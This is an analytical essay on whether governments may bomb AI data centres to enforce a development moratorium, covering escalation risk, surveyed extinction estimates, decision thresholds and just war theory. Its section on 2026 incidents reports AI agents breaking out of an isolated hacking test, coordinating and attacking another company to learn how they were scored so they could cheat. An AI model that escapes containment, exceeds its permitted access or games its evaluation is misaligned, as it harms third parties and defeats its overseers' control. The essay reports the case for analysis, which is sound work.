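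A government could also try to make losing the race less frightening. RAND has published a strategy called AGI Rideout. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities, without restricting the pace of AI progress. If American leaders thought they could survive a rival's lead, they would have less reason to bomb the rival. But this strategy would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence that escaped control.

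### The Stokes report

A report by Jacob Stokes brought the idea of striking Chinese data centers into the news in September 2026. Stokes is a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He does not predict that either country will build it.

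Stokes examines a series of increasingly risky options for a state whose rival is pulling ahead. They include diplomacy, faster American development, espionage, acquiring the rival's technology and cyber operations, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026). Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He writes that the last option, attacking with missiles and bombs, "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He also warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other, according to the Bulgarian news article *Съветник на Обама* (Dir.bg).

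None of the nine recommendations in Stokes's executive summary is to carry out military strikes. The most relevant one is to run an exercise exploring in what circumstances and how Washington might try to keep China from reaching AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's headline therefore misrepresents him. So does the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), which calls the strikes a recommendation. That summary does not represent the OECD's official views. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) is closer to what Stokes proposed.

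Stokes went further than listing options. At an online event, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. Such planning can make an attack easier to order, but it can also show planners that an attack would be a bad idea. RAND already runs crisis exercises about AI. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a simulated national security adviser guides the discussion as participants work out what an AI emergency would mean.

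Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed to CNAS's ties to the American government and suggested that such ideas could become official policy. It also cited unnamed American analysts who think an attack on Chinese data centers would risk war between two nuclear-armed states. The newspaper treated a think tank's discussion of one option, which came with warnings, as evidence of what Washington might intend. This is a small example of how preparations for a last resort can look to the other side.

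According to Azernews, the American outlet Futurism objected that AGI "remains a fantasy" and argued that fear of it could serve to justify preparing for war. This is a fair warning about acting on speculation, but Stokes says he is only assuming AGI for the sake of analysis. TechRadar raised the harder question of whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers. A government that fears domination would find it hard to answer no, because if the danger is that a rival will control superintelligence, each country can make the same case against the other.

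Stokes's analysis also weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically give its owner geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. Leaders who accepted that view would lack one of the main beliefs that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack. According to Dir.bg, the report does not consider how China would probably respond to the bombing of its data centers, which is the most important information for estimating q.

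### Threatening force and using it

Threatening a strike carries a much lower expected death toll than striking immediately if the threat is likely to work. Suppose a coalition's threat has a 95% chance of persuading a government to close a suspected site, and a strike would have a 10% chance of starting a war. The coalition would have to strike in 5% of cases, so making the threat carries a 0.5% chance of war. If such a war would kill a billion people, the expected toll is 5 million deaths for the threat, compared with 100 million for an immediate strike.

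Once the government has refused, the coalition faces the full 10% risk. It may also have learned more about the site, perhaps that it is too small to matter much. If the coalition had not publicly promised to strike, it could still back down. Such a promise deters because it makes backing down difficult, so a coalition that had made one might attack anyway to protect its reputation, which could lead to a war that nobody would have chosen.

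The target can also make commitments. Delaney lists a credible American commitment to severe retaliation as one policy for people who would rather the United States race than submit to MAIM. Yudkowsky wants a coalition to announce in advance that it will destroy unmonitored clusters. Either commitment might prevent a war if only one side made it. If both sides did and the project went ahead, neither would have left itself a peaceful option.

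The target of a vague threat may not believe it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it didn't act on, so American leaders might mistake a real warning for a bluff. A coalition could reduce this danger by committing firmly to sanctions and deciding whether to strike only after seeing the evidence. MIRI's draft treaty would allow this, since it permits states to use force but doesn't require them to. Diplomatic channels with China about AI, which Stokes recommends, would also help, because an attacker could use them to explain what it wanted and where it would stop.

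Even a threat that nobody carries out can increase the risk of war over time. Governments that expect an attack have reason to hide their projects, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that rivals would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Suppose that each year there were a 1% chance that somebody misread the evidence and started a war. Over the thirty years that Yudkowsky thinks safety research might need, the total risk would be about 26%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 3%. A moratorium enforced by threats for decades therefore needs a very low rate of mistakes.

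### Nuclear-armed targets and others

The most dangerous target is a country that could respond with nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centers will be inside those countries' own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A conventional strike on one would hit a nuclear power's homeland, and the defenders might have only minutes to work out whether it was nuclear. Delaney notes that China apparently can't strike the United States with long-range missiles in a way that Americans would know was not nuclear.

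Such an attack would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with missiles and drones in May 2025 and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Governments usually have strong reasons to stop before a conflict destroys them. But India and Pakistan were not fighting over a technology that either expected to make the other permanently dominant. A government that thought it was about to lose its sovereignty forever might take much larger risks.

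Nuclear weapons can also reduce the motive to attack. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon, and that dozens of warheads might survive. Leaders who believed this could let a rival get ahead without expecting to lose their country, so they would have less reason to start a war over a data center. Goldstein and Salib, however, ask whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. A state that expected this might strike before its arsenal became useless.

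A country without nuclear weapons can do less damage if it retaliates. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a wider war, but it may have chosen those targets partly because it expected little retaliation. Weaker countries can still attack the attacker's allies and businesses. While the United States was attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Middle East. A country without nuclear weapons may also have a nuclear-armed protector.

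The risk of war therefore depends heavily on who is in the coalition. If the United States and China enforced a moratorium together, a small holdout would have few powerful countries to turn to, and q might be low. The danger would be greatest if one of them broke the moratorium and the other tried to stop it. MAIM is a theory about that second case, so its risks are a poor guide to joint action against a small country.

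### How large is the escalation risk?

Delaney's figures are relevant to q, although he was not estimating it. He gives the United States a 60% chance of backing down after an effective Chinese attack, which leaves a 40% chance that it would not. Combined with his other two figures, this implies about a 17% chance that China launches an effective attack and the United States refuses to back down.

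The United States could refuse to back down without going to war, for example by continuing its work in better-protected data centers. It might also retaliate first and back down later. His 40% also covers attacks as mild as cyber sabotage, and Washington would probably find a missile strike on American soil harder to accept. He based the numbers on his own judgment of the published arguments, not on a count of similar cases.

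Other work describes what would raise or lower the risk. Burdette and Demelash identify the beliefs that make an attack more likely, Stokes ranks the options by how dangerous they are, and *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* draws on the history of nuclear proliferation and earlier shifts in power. This work is useful for comparing two policies, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular strike has a 1% or a 30% chance of starting a war.

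History doesn't narrow the range much either, since no state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from building AI. For a strike on the American or Chinese mainland, it would be hard to rule out either a 1% or a 30% chance of war. In the earlier example, where a strike removes 20% of the risk but might start a war that kills a billion people, going from a 1% to a 30% chance of war would raise the threshold from about 0.6% to almost 19%.

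## What does uncertainty about the probability do to the case?

The baseline risk, p, is as hard to estimate as the escalation risk. Published estimates run from 0.08% to 80%, partly because people were answering different questions. The earlier example's strike, with its threshold of 6.25%, looks right on some of these estimates and terrible on others.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

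AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. The latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. One question asks how probable it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording for the 2023 round, and AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged. The question sets no date and does not tell respondents to assume that anyone builds superintelligence.

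Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents a slightly different version of the question, such as one limited to the next hundred years. Across all versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, so worried people might have been overrepresented. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations did not mention risk, and that in 2023 the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. This is good evidence that an excess of worried researchers did not produce the result. It also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered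 the subject.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change experts' forecasts. The same respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected every occupation to be automatable only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Answers about extinction varied less, with a median of 5% or 10% for every version of the question in 2023. But for a strike with a threshold of 6.25%, the difference between 5% and 10% would reverse the decision.

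The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The definition includes disasters that most people would survive, but leaves out a permanent loss of control that killed few people.

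The panel's experts also disagree about questions that are much easier to check. In 2025, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. FRI's older tournament, which Hadshar describes, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It ended before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

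Individual researchers often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, published his in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the figure that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave the BBC. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews with Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving. Marcus Williams's figure comes second-hand from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers, including the three professors in the table.

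| Who | Outcome | Date or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
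| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Gothenburg | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | 60–80% |

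Williams's estimate comes closest to what the threshold formula requires, because it assumes that governments do not act. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. In the Nordic poll, some researchers called the risk low and others said too little was known to give a figure. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

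These individuals are not a fair sample. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that interviewed Nanda and Irving, says the same of its own series, which features people it could reach through its contacts. An audience can be just as unrepresentative. Before the discussion at a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees gave an average estimate of 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey.

Some alarming percentages refer to disasters much smaller than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, but $100 billion in financial losses could count as catastrophic. FRI's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Using either figure for p in a calculation that assumes 8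 billion deaths would vastly exaggerate the case for force.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test had not known about the attack, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

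The incident strengthens the early steps of the argument about losing control, which already had the better evidence. The agents worked together towards an aim nobody had intended and got past the barriers around them. The incident adds much less to the later steps. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat. They didn't try to kill anyone, and the incident doesn't show whether people could stop a far more capable system that tried to.

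The incident should raise someone's estimate less if it was likely to happen anyway. Suppose an observer starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks such an attack was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, her odds become 2 to 9 and her estimate rises to about 18%. If she thinks careless testing would have led to such an attack in almost any world, she might use a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2, and her estimate would rise only to about 12%.

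No good survey shows how researchers changed their minds, because AI Impacts and FRI both collected their answers before July. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, while 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, and Cybernews did not ask for the probability of extinction.

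The incidents matter for domestic regulation whether or not they change anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. A company whose software attacks another company has already caused the kind of harm that governments normally regulate, and inspectors could check whether its tests are properly isolated. But a government considering an air strike needs evidence of a much larger danger.

### Why the average can be enough

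If a government has to decide now and wants to minimize expected deaths, its uncertainty about p, the probability of catastrophe, makes no difference by itself. The expected gain is p × r × L, so doubling p doubles the gain, and only the average value of p affects the decision.

Suppose a government thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. It is considering a strike that would remove 20% of the risk, with 8 billion lives at stake and 100 million expected deaths from war. If p is 1%, the strike saves an expected 16 million lives and causes 100 million deaths, a net loss of 84 million lives. If p is 30%, it saves 480 million, a net gain of 380 million. The average is a net gain of 148 million. A government certain that p was 15.5%, halfway between the two, would calculate the same expected gain.

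Skeptics are wrong to argue that governments should do nothing because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Not knowing whether a risk is 1% or 30% is no reason to act as though it were 1%. This applies to both inspections and force, but the uncertainty doesn't strengthen the case for enforcement either. Advocates still need the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, to be above the threshold that justifies the measure.

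In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that averages mislead when a catastrophe depends on several steps and the probability of each is very uncertain. If a catastrophe requires three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, then each step's average probability is 50% and the average risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But in half of the eight possible combinations, the risk is below 1%. The average is high mainly because of the one combination in which all three steps are likely, where the risk is about 73%. Bates's best estimate of the risk from AI is 1.6%, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

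A government that must decide at once should still use the average, since it can't rule out the worst combination. Bates's point matters if the government can find out which combination it faces before it acts. The point also helps explain why the mean in the AI Impacts survey is almost twice the median. Someone who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean, 18.3%, but that figure depends heavily on a minority with very high estimates.

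### When is it worth waiting?

In the strike example, the government would regret attacking if p turned out to be 1%. If it could learn the truth first, it would attack only if p was 30%. It would then have a 50% chance of gaining 380 million lives and would otherwise do nothing, so its expected gain would be 190 million lives instead of 148 million.

The extra 42 million lives are about 0.5% of 8 billion. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay adds more than about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the project is close to success, even a short delay could add that much. The advantage would also disappear if the target used the delay to protect its chips, so that a later strike removed 16.5% of the risk instead of 20%.

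For waiting to help, the investigation must also be accurate enough to change the government's decision. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a reassuring result, there would still be a 20% chance that p was 30%, and the strike would still save about 9 million lives in expectation. The government would attack whatever the result, so waiting would gain nothing. An investigation that was right 90% of the time would be worth about 19 million lives, because a reassuring result would then stop the attack.

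Evidence about p may be much weaker. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. They searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030, and expected the answer to one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap. So a government could wait for years and still face much the same disagreement.

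Facts about a particular building are easier to learn. In the earlier example of a suspected site, the coalition was 60% sure its suspicion was correct, and an immediate strike would save an expected 44 million lives on balance. If inspectors could settle the question first, the coalition would strike only when the suspicion was right, and the expected gain would rise to 84 million. The host might refuse to admit them, but even a short delay for satellite images or interviews could be worthwhile.

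Advocates of force reply, correctly, that waiting can be irreversible too, since nobody can undo a superintelligence's escape. This is their best argument for acting before all the evidence is in. But a war can't be undone either, so the argument justifies a strike only if the project is likely to pass the point of no return before anyone could learn more. The coalition would have to estimate that likelihood too.

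Uncertainty about p, the probability of catastrophe, weakens the case for a long moratorium much more than the case for inspections. The trillion-dollar inspection system had a threshold of 0.125%, so it is worth having whether p is 1% or 30%. Since learning which figure is right would not change the decision, there is no reason to wait. Inspections also produce information, and governments can stop them if the danger turns out to be small. If a long moratorium cost $100 trillion in lost benefits, its threshold would be about 12.6%, which is between the two possible values of p, so learning more first could be valuable. Governments could lift the moratorium later, but they could not recover the years of medical research it had delayed.

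Grace similarly sees little reason to think the forecasts in her own survey are highly reliable. She suggests that the right response to them is often urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

### Do the estimates deserve any weight?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would not put these numbers into a formula. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they explain that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so they consider the published probabilities little more than speculation that looks precise because it comes with a number.

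A good forecasting record doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because we can learn little about forecasters' skill from a rare event. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%. If the century passes safely, that result will favor the first forecaster only slightly, since the first gave it a 98% chance and the second gave it 90%. If the catastrophe happens, it might leave no one alive to compare the forecasts.

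They also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk, and Englander doubts that they can be confident of this if nobody can forecast such things. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because the choice between rushing a technology and regulating it already depends on guesses about its benefits and harms. For example, a government that permits the training of a powerful model is betting that the model is safe enough.

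These replies show that doing nothing is not a neutral choice, but they don't make the estimates any better. A government can partly avoid this problem by first calculating the threshold for a measure and then checking whether any plausible estimate would change the decision. The inspection system's threshold of 0.125% is below every figure in the table of estimates, so the government can approve inspections without deciding which figure is right. For a strike with a threshold of 6.25%, the decision depends on whose estimate the government believes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody's estimate deserves that much trust, the government can still justify inspections but not the strike.

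Taken literally, the argument about legitimacy would rule out much ordinary regulation. Governments limit pesticides, air pollution and bank lending even though reasonable people dispute the dangers. They also protect people from risks that those people never agreed to. A company that trains a dangerous model may endanger billions of people who had no say, much as a badly run chemical plant endangers its neighbors.

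Those are good replies for licensing and inspection at home. The people who bear the burden can vote against the law or challenge it in court, and the legislature can repeal it if it relied on a bad estimate. But a foreign strike, like AI development, puts people in danger without their consent, including those near the data center and everyone who might die in a resulting war. A government can't defend the strike by citing the rights of people exposed to AI while ignoring the rights of people the strike endangers. Governments do go to war on disputed estimates, but that is little reason to think they should.

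Concern about the risk extends beyond AI researchers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, most of the national security experts who responded put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. This makes the worry harder to dismiss as fringe. But people who find a risk intolerable may still disagree about the remedy. Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, yet according to Portfolio, 34% wanted AI to advance faster over the next five years and 34% wanted it to advance more slowly.

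### When any state can act alone

If several states can each decide to use force, the most alarmed state may decide for all of them. Suppose ten states study the same harmless site, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that an attack is justified. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

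The unilateralist's curse can operate even if every government is careful and well-meaning. The state that attacks is likely to be the one that most overestimates the danger or most underestimates the risk of war. If only one government wants to strike, it should take the others' disagreement as evidence that it may be wrong, unless it knows something they don't.

MIRI's draft treaty is exposed to this problem because it lets a state attack without the Executive Council's recommendation. Fewer than ten states could actually strike a well-defended data center, and if only three could, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would fall to 27%. If the treaty required two of ten states to agree before anyone attacked, the chance of a mistaken attack would be about 26%. If it required six, the chance would be far below 1%.

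Requiring all ten states to agree creates the opposite danger. If the site really were about to produce a fatal superintelligence, and each state had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmless, the rule would block the attack 65% of the time. Which mistake is worse depends on p and on the expected deaths in a war. The higher someone's estimate of p, the more they will worry about a wrongful veto compared with a reckless attack.

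A mistaken inspection does much less damage than a mistaken attack. If one nervous government asks for a search of a harmless site, the host loses some time and perhaps some secrets. Governments can therefore let one state start an inspection while requiring several to approve an attack.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

Ten governments may not provide ten independent judgments, and their agreement adds little when they rely on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Several allied agencies also believed that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who talked to German intelligence and later admitted that he had lied.

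The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had no stockpiles. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The evidence had begun to change before the war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Waiting would have given governments time to learn more, but they would have had to keep troops in the region and sanctions in place.

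Some American officials had already argued for acting on very weak evidence. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney took this position in November 2001, after learning that Pakistani scientists might have helped al-Qaeda seek a nuclear weapon. Cheney held that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the United States had to respond as though it were certain.

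A 1% chance of a terrible event can be well worth acting on, but treating it as 100% multiplies the expected benefit of the response by a hundred. In the earlier example of the suspected site, suppose the coalition is only 1% sure of its suspicion. Multiplying this by the other three probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.03 percentage points of risk removed. The attack would then save an expected 2.4 million lives, while the war would kill an expected 100 million people, about 40 times as many. If the coalition treats its suspicion as certain, the expected benefit appears to be 240 million lives, and the attack looks justified.

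Even a fairly accurate detection method would mostly flag innocent sites if forbidden projects were rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 server rooms large enough to break the training limit, and 5 of them do. Intelligence analysts correctly flag 90% of the forbidden projects but also flag 2% of the innocent rooms. They would flag between 4 and 5 forbidden projects and about 20 innocent sites, so fewer than one in five flagged sites would be breaking the limit. Inspectors could visit all of these sites in a few weeks. A coalition that bombed them would destroy about 20 innocent sites, such as businesses, laboratories or hospital computer rooms, and kill some of the people who worked there.

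## Is it ethical to use force against a threat that is only probable?

A strike on a harmless site kills people who never endangered anybody. The threshold formula weighs their deaths against the lives the strike might save. *You can't trust violence*, a forum post that opposes private attacks on AI companies, says it is hard to think of a more legitimate use of violence than a government preventing everyone's death. That is persuasive if the government knows everyone would otherwise die, but a coalition looking at a foreign data center would usually know only that it might be dangerous.

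### One data center and 200 staff

Suppose a country that never joined the moratorium is training a large model at a data center with 200 staff. Forty of them are engineers, and the other 160 guard, clean and maintain the building. The center shares its power supply with a nearby town, so destroying the center would cut power to the hospital and kill an expected 100 residents. The coalition's analysts see a 5% chance that the project will cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. The host country's scientists put the chance close to zero. A strike would kill all the staff and have a 50% chance of stopping the project. The host is too weak to start a wider war.

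The analysts estimate that the strike reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points. That would save an expected 200 million lives, with 300 lives lost.

Under most moral theories, such a sum does not settle the matter. A surgeon who killed a healthy visitor and used the organs to save five patients would save a net four lives, and nearly everyone would call it murder. Deontologists, the philosophers who defend side constraints, would say that the visitor has a right not to be killed, even to save five others. The staff of the data center have the same right. Deontologists can accept killing in self-defense or in a just war, but they require a reason why these particular people may be killed, as well as a favorable total.

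Just war theory is the oldest attempt to give such reasons. Philosophers worked it out for invasions and armies, and very few have applied it to AI development.

### Just cause

A state needs a just cause to go to war, usually defense against an attack. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that a state may strike first, but only against a "sufficient threat". The enemy must clearly intend to do harm, its preparations must make that intent dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He rejects purely preventive war because the soldiers it kills may not have been threatening anyone.

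Walzer's main example is the Six Day War of 1967. In May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Egypt could leave its regular army on the border indefinitely, whereas Israel depended on reservists whom it could not keep mobilized for long. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer considers this a clear case of legitimate anticipation, even though he thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war.

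The data center meets only some of Walzer's conditions. Waiting may well increase the risk, since the developers could copy a finished model, but nobody there intends to hurt anyone. Walzer also writes that an ordinary arms buildup is not a threat unless it breaks a formal or tacit agreement. A moratorium member that cheated would have broken such an agreement, but this country never agreed to any limit.

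Advocates of the strike could reply that intent matters in Walzer's theory because weapons usually do no harm until somebody decides to use them. A superintelligence that escaped control could do harm without anyone deciding to use it, so its builders' good intentions would protect nobody. This is a reasonable extension of his view. A country might similarly have grounds to act against a neighbor that ran a failing nuclear reactor on the border.

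However, intent is also evidence of a threat, so the extended view needs other evidence in its place. Anyone could see Egypt's troops and hear Nasser's speeches, but the 5% estimate depends on a theory about future AI that the host's scientists reject. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, argues that the morality of preventive war depends on the degree and kind of evidence for the threat. Satellite images might show that the site has enough chips to break the training limit, but they could not show that the model would escape or kill anyone.

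David Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, objects to preventive war on grounds that even people who judge acts by their results can accept. He asks what would happen if most states followed a given rule most of the time. Under a rule that allowed war whenever fighting early was better than fighting late, India and Pakistan could each attack the other, as could the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Leaders would have to predict a rival's behavior years ahead, but reasonable people disagree about such predictions and frightened people make them badly. The rule would also create new dangers, because each rival would know that the other was entitled to attack first. Luban mentions that dishonest governments could exaggerate threats, as with Iraq in 2003, but he gives more weight to the objections that apply to honest governments.

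He makes an exception for serious threats from rogue states. Hitler had praised aggression and practiced violence for years before Germany rearmed, so Britain and France had much more than a guess to go on. Under this narrow exception, only the threatened country may act, the threat must physically endanger its people or territory, and the target's deliberate acts must be what makes the threat grave.

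These limits do not fit superintelligence well. If it threatens everyone, a rule that only potential victims may use force excludes no country. A peaceful democracy could lose control of an AI as easily as a dictatorship, so the character of the regime is a poor guide to the danger. The host is training the model deliberately, but any catastrophe would be an accident. The strike therefore falls outside Luban's exception as he wrote it.

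A treaty could meet part of his objection, because a rule that allows force only against sites above a fixed computing limit is much narrower than a general license for preventive war. But states outside the treaty might claim the same right and set their own limits.

### Does the threat have to be imminent?

Suppose training will finish in three months, and any catastrophe would come years later. The threat is then not imminent, which traditional just war theory would count against the strike. Philosophers disagree about why imminence matters.

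On one view, the imminence of a threat matters only as a sign that force is necessary. If a man runs at you with a knife, you can be fairly sure that he means to stab you and that you have no time to call the police. But suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner on Sunday that he will kill her on Friday, and her only chance to overpower him comes on Monday. Few people would want her to wait. By the same reasoning, a coalition could strike years before the expected harm if the end of training really was its last chance to prevent it.

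Others think imminence matters in itself, because people who have not yet acted can still change their minds. The kidnapper has already wronged his prisoner by locking her up, which may be why she needn't wait before using force. The engineers have done nothing comparable, and they might find a flaw in the model, decide against releasing it or run out of money.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan takes a position between these views. *Individual Liability in War* discusses a person who is threatened with death if he disobeys an unjust order. McMahan thinks this person may not kill whoever is threatening him before he disobeys if he could defend himself almost as well afterwards. A coalition that followed this principle would have to wait whenever it could act later with nearly the same chance of success.

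All of these views are harder to apply when the last chance to prevent a harm comes early. The longer the gap between the strike and the harm, the more things have to go wrong for the harm to occur, and the harder it is to estimate the probability that they will. A coalition might therefore have too little evidence to justify a strike even if it is right that it will never have another chance.

### Necessity and proportionality

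Force is necessary only if milder measures would fail. Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they would be about as effective, though he doubts anyone can say in advance how long to try them. Scher and colleagues likewise treat air strikes as a last resort. In the data center case, the coalition would first have to try withholding chips, asking to inspect the site and offering the host something in return for stopping.

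The government could also warn the staff to leave. Suppose a warning would spare all 200 of them but give the developers time to save some of their work, reducing the strike's chance of stopping the project from 50% to 40%. On the analysts' estimate, that reduction would mean 40 million more expected deaths. A government that only compared expected deaths would therefore give no warning, but one that took the staff's rights seriously might accept a somewhat less effective strike, just as the police accept that some suspects will escape because officers may not shoot through a crowd.

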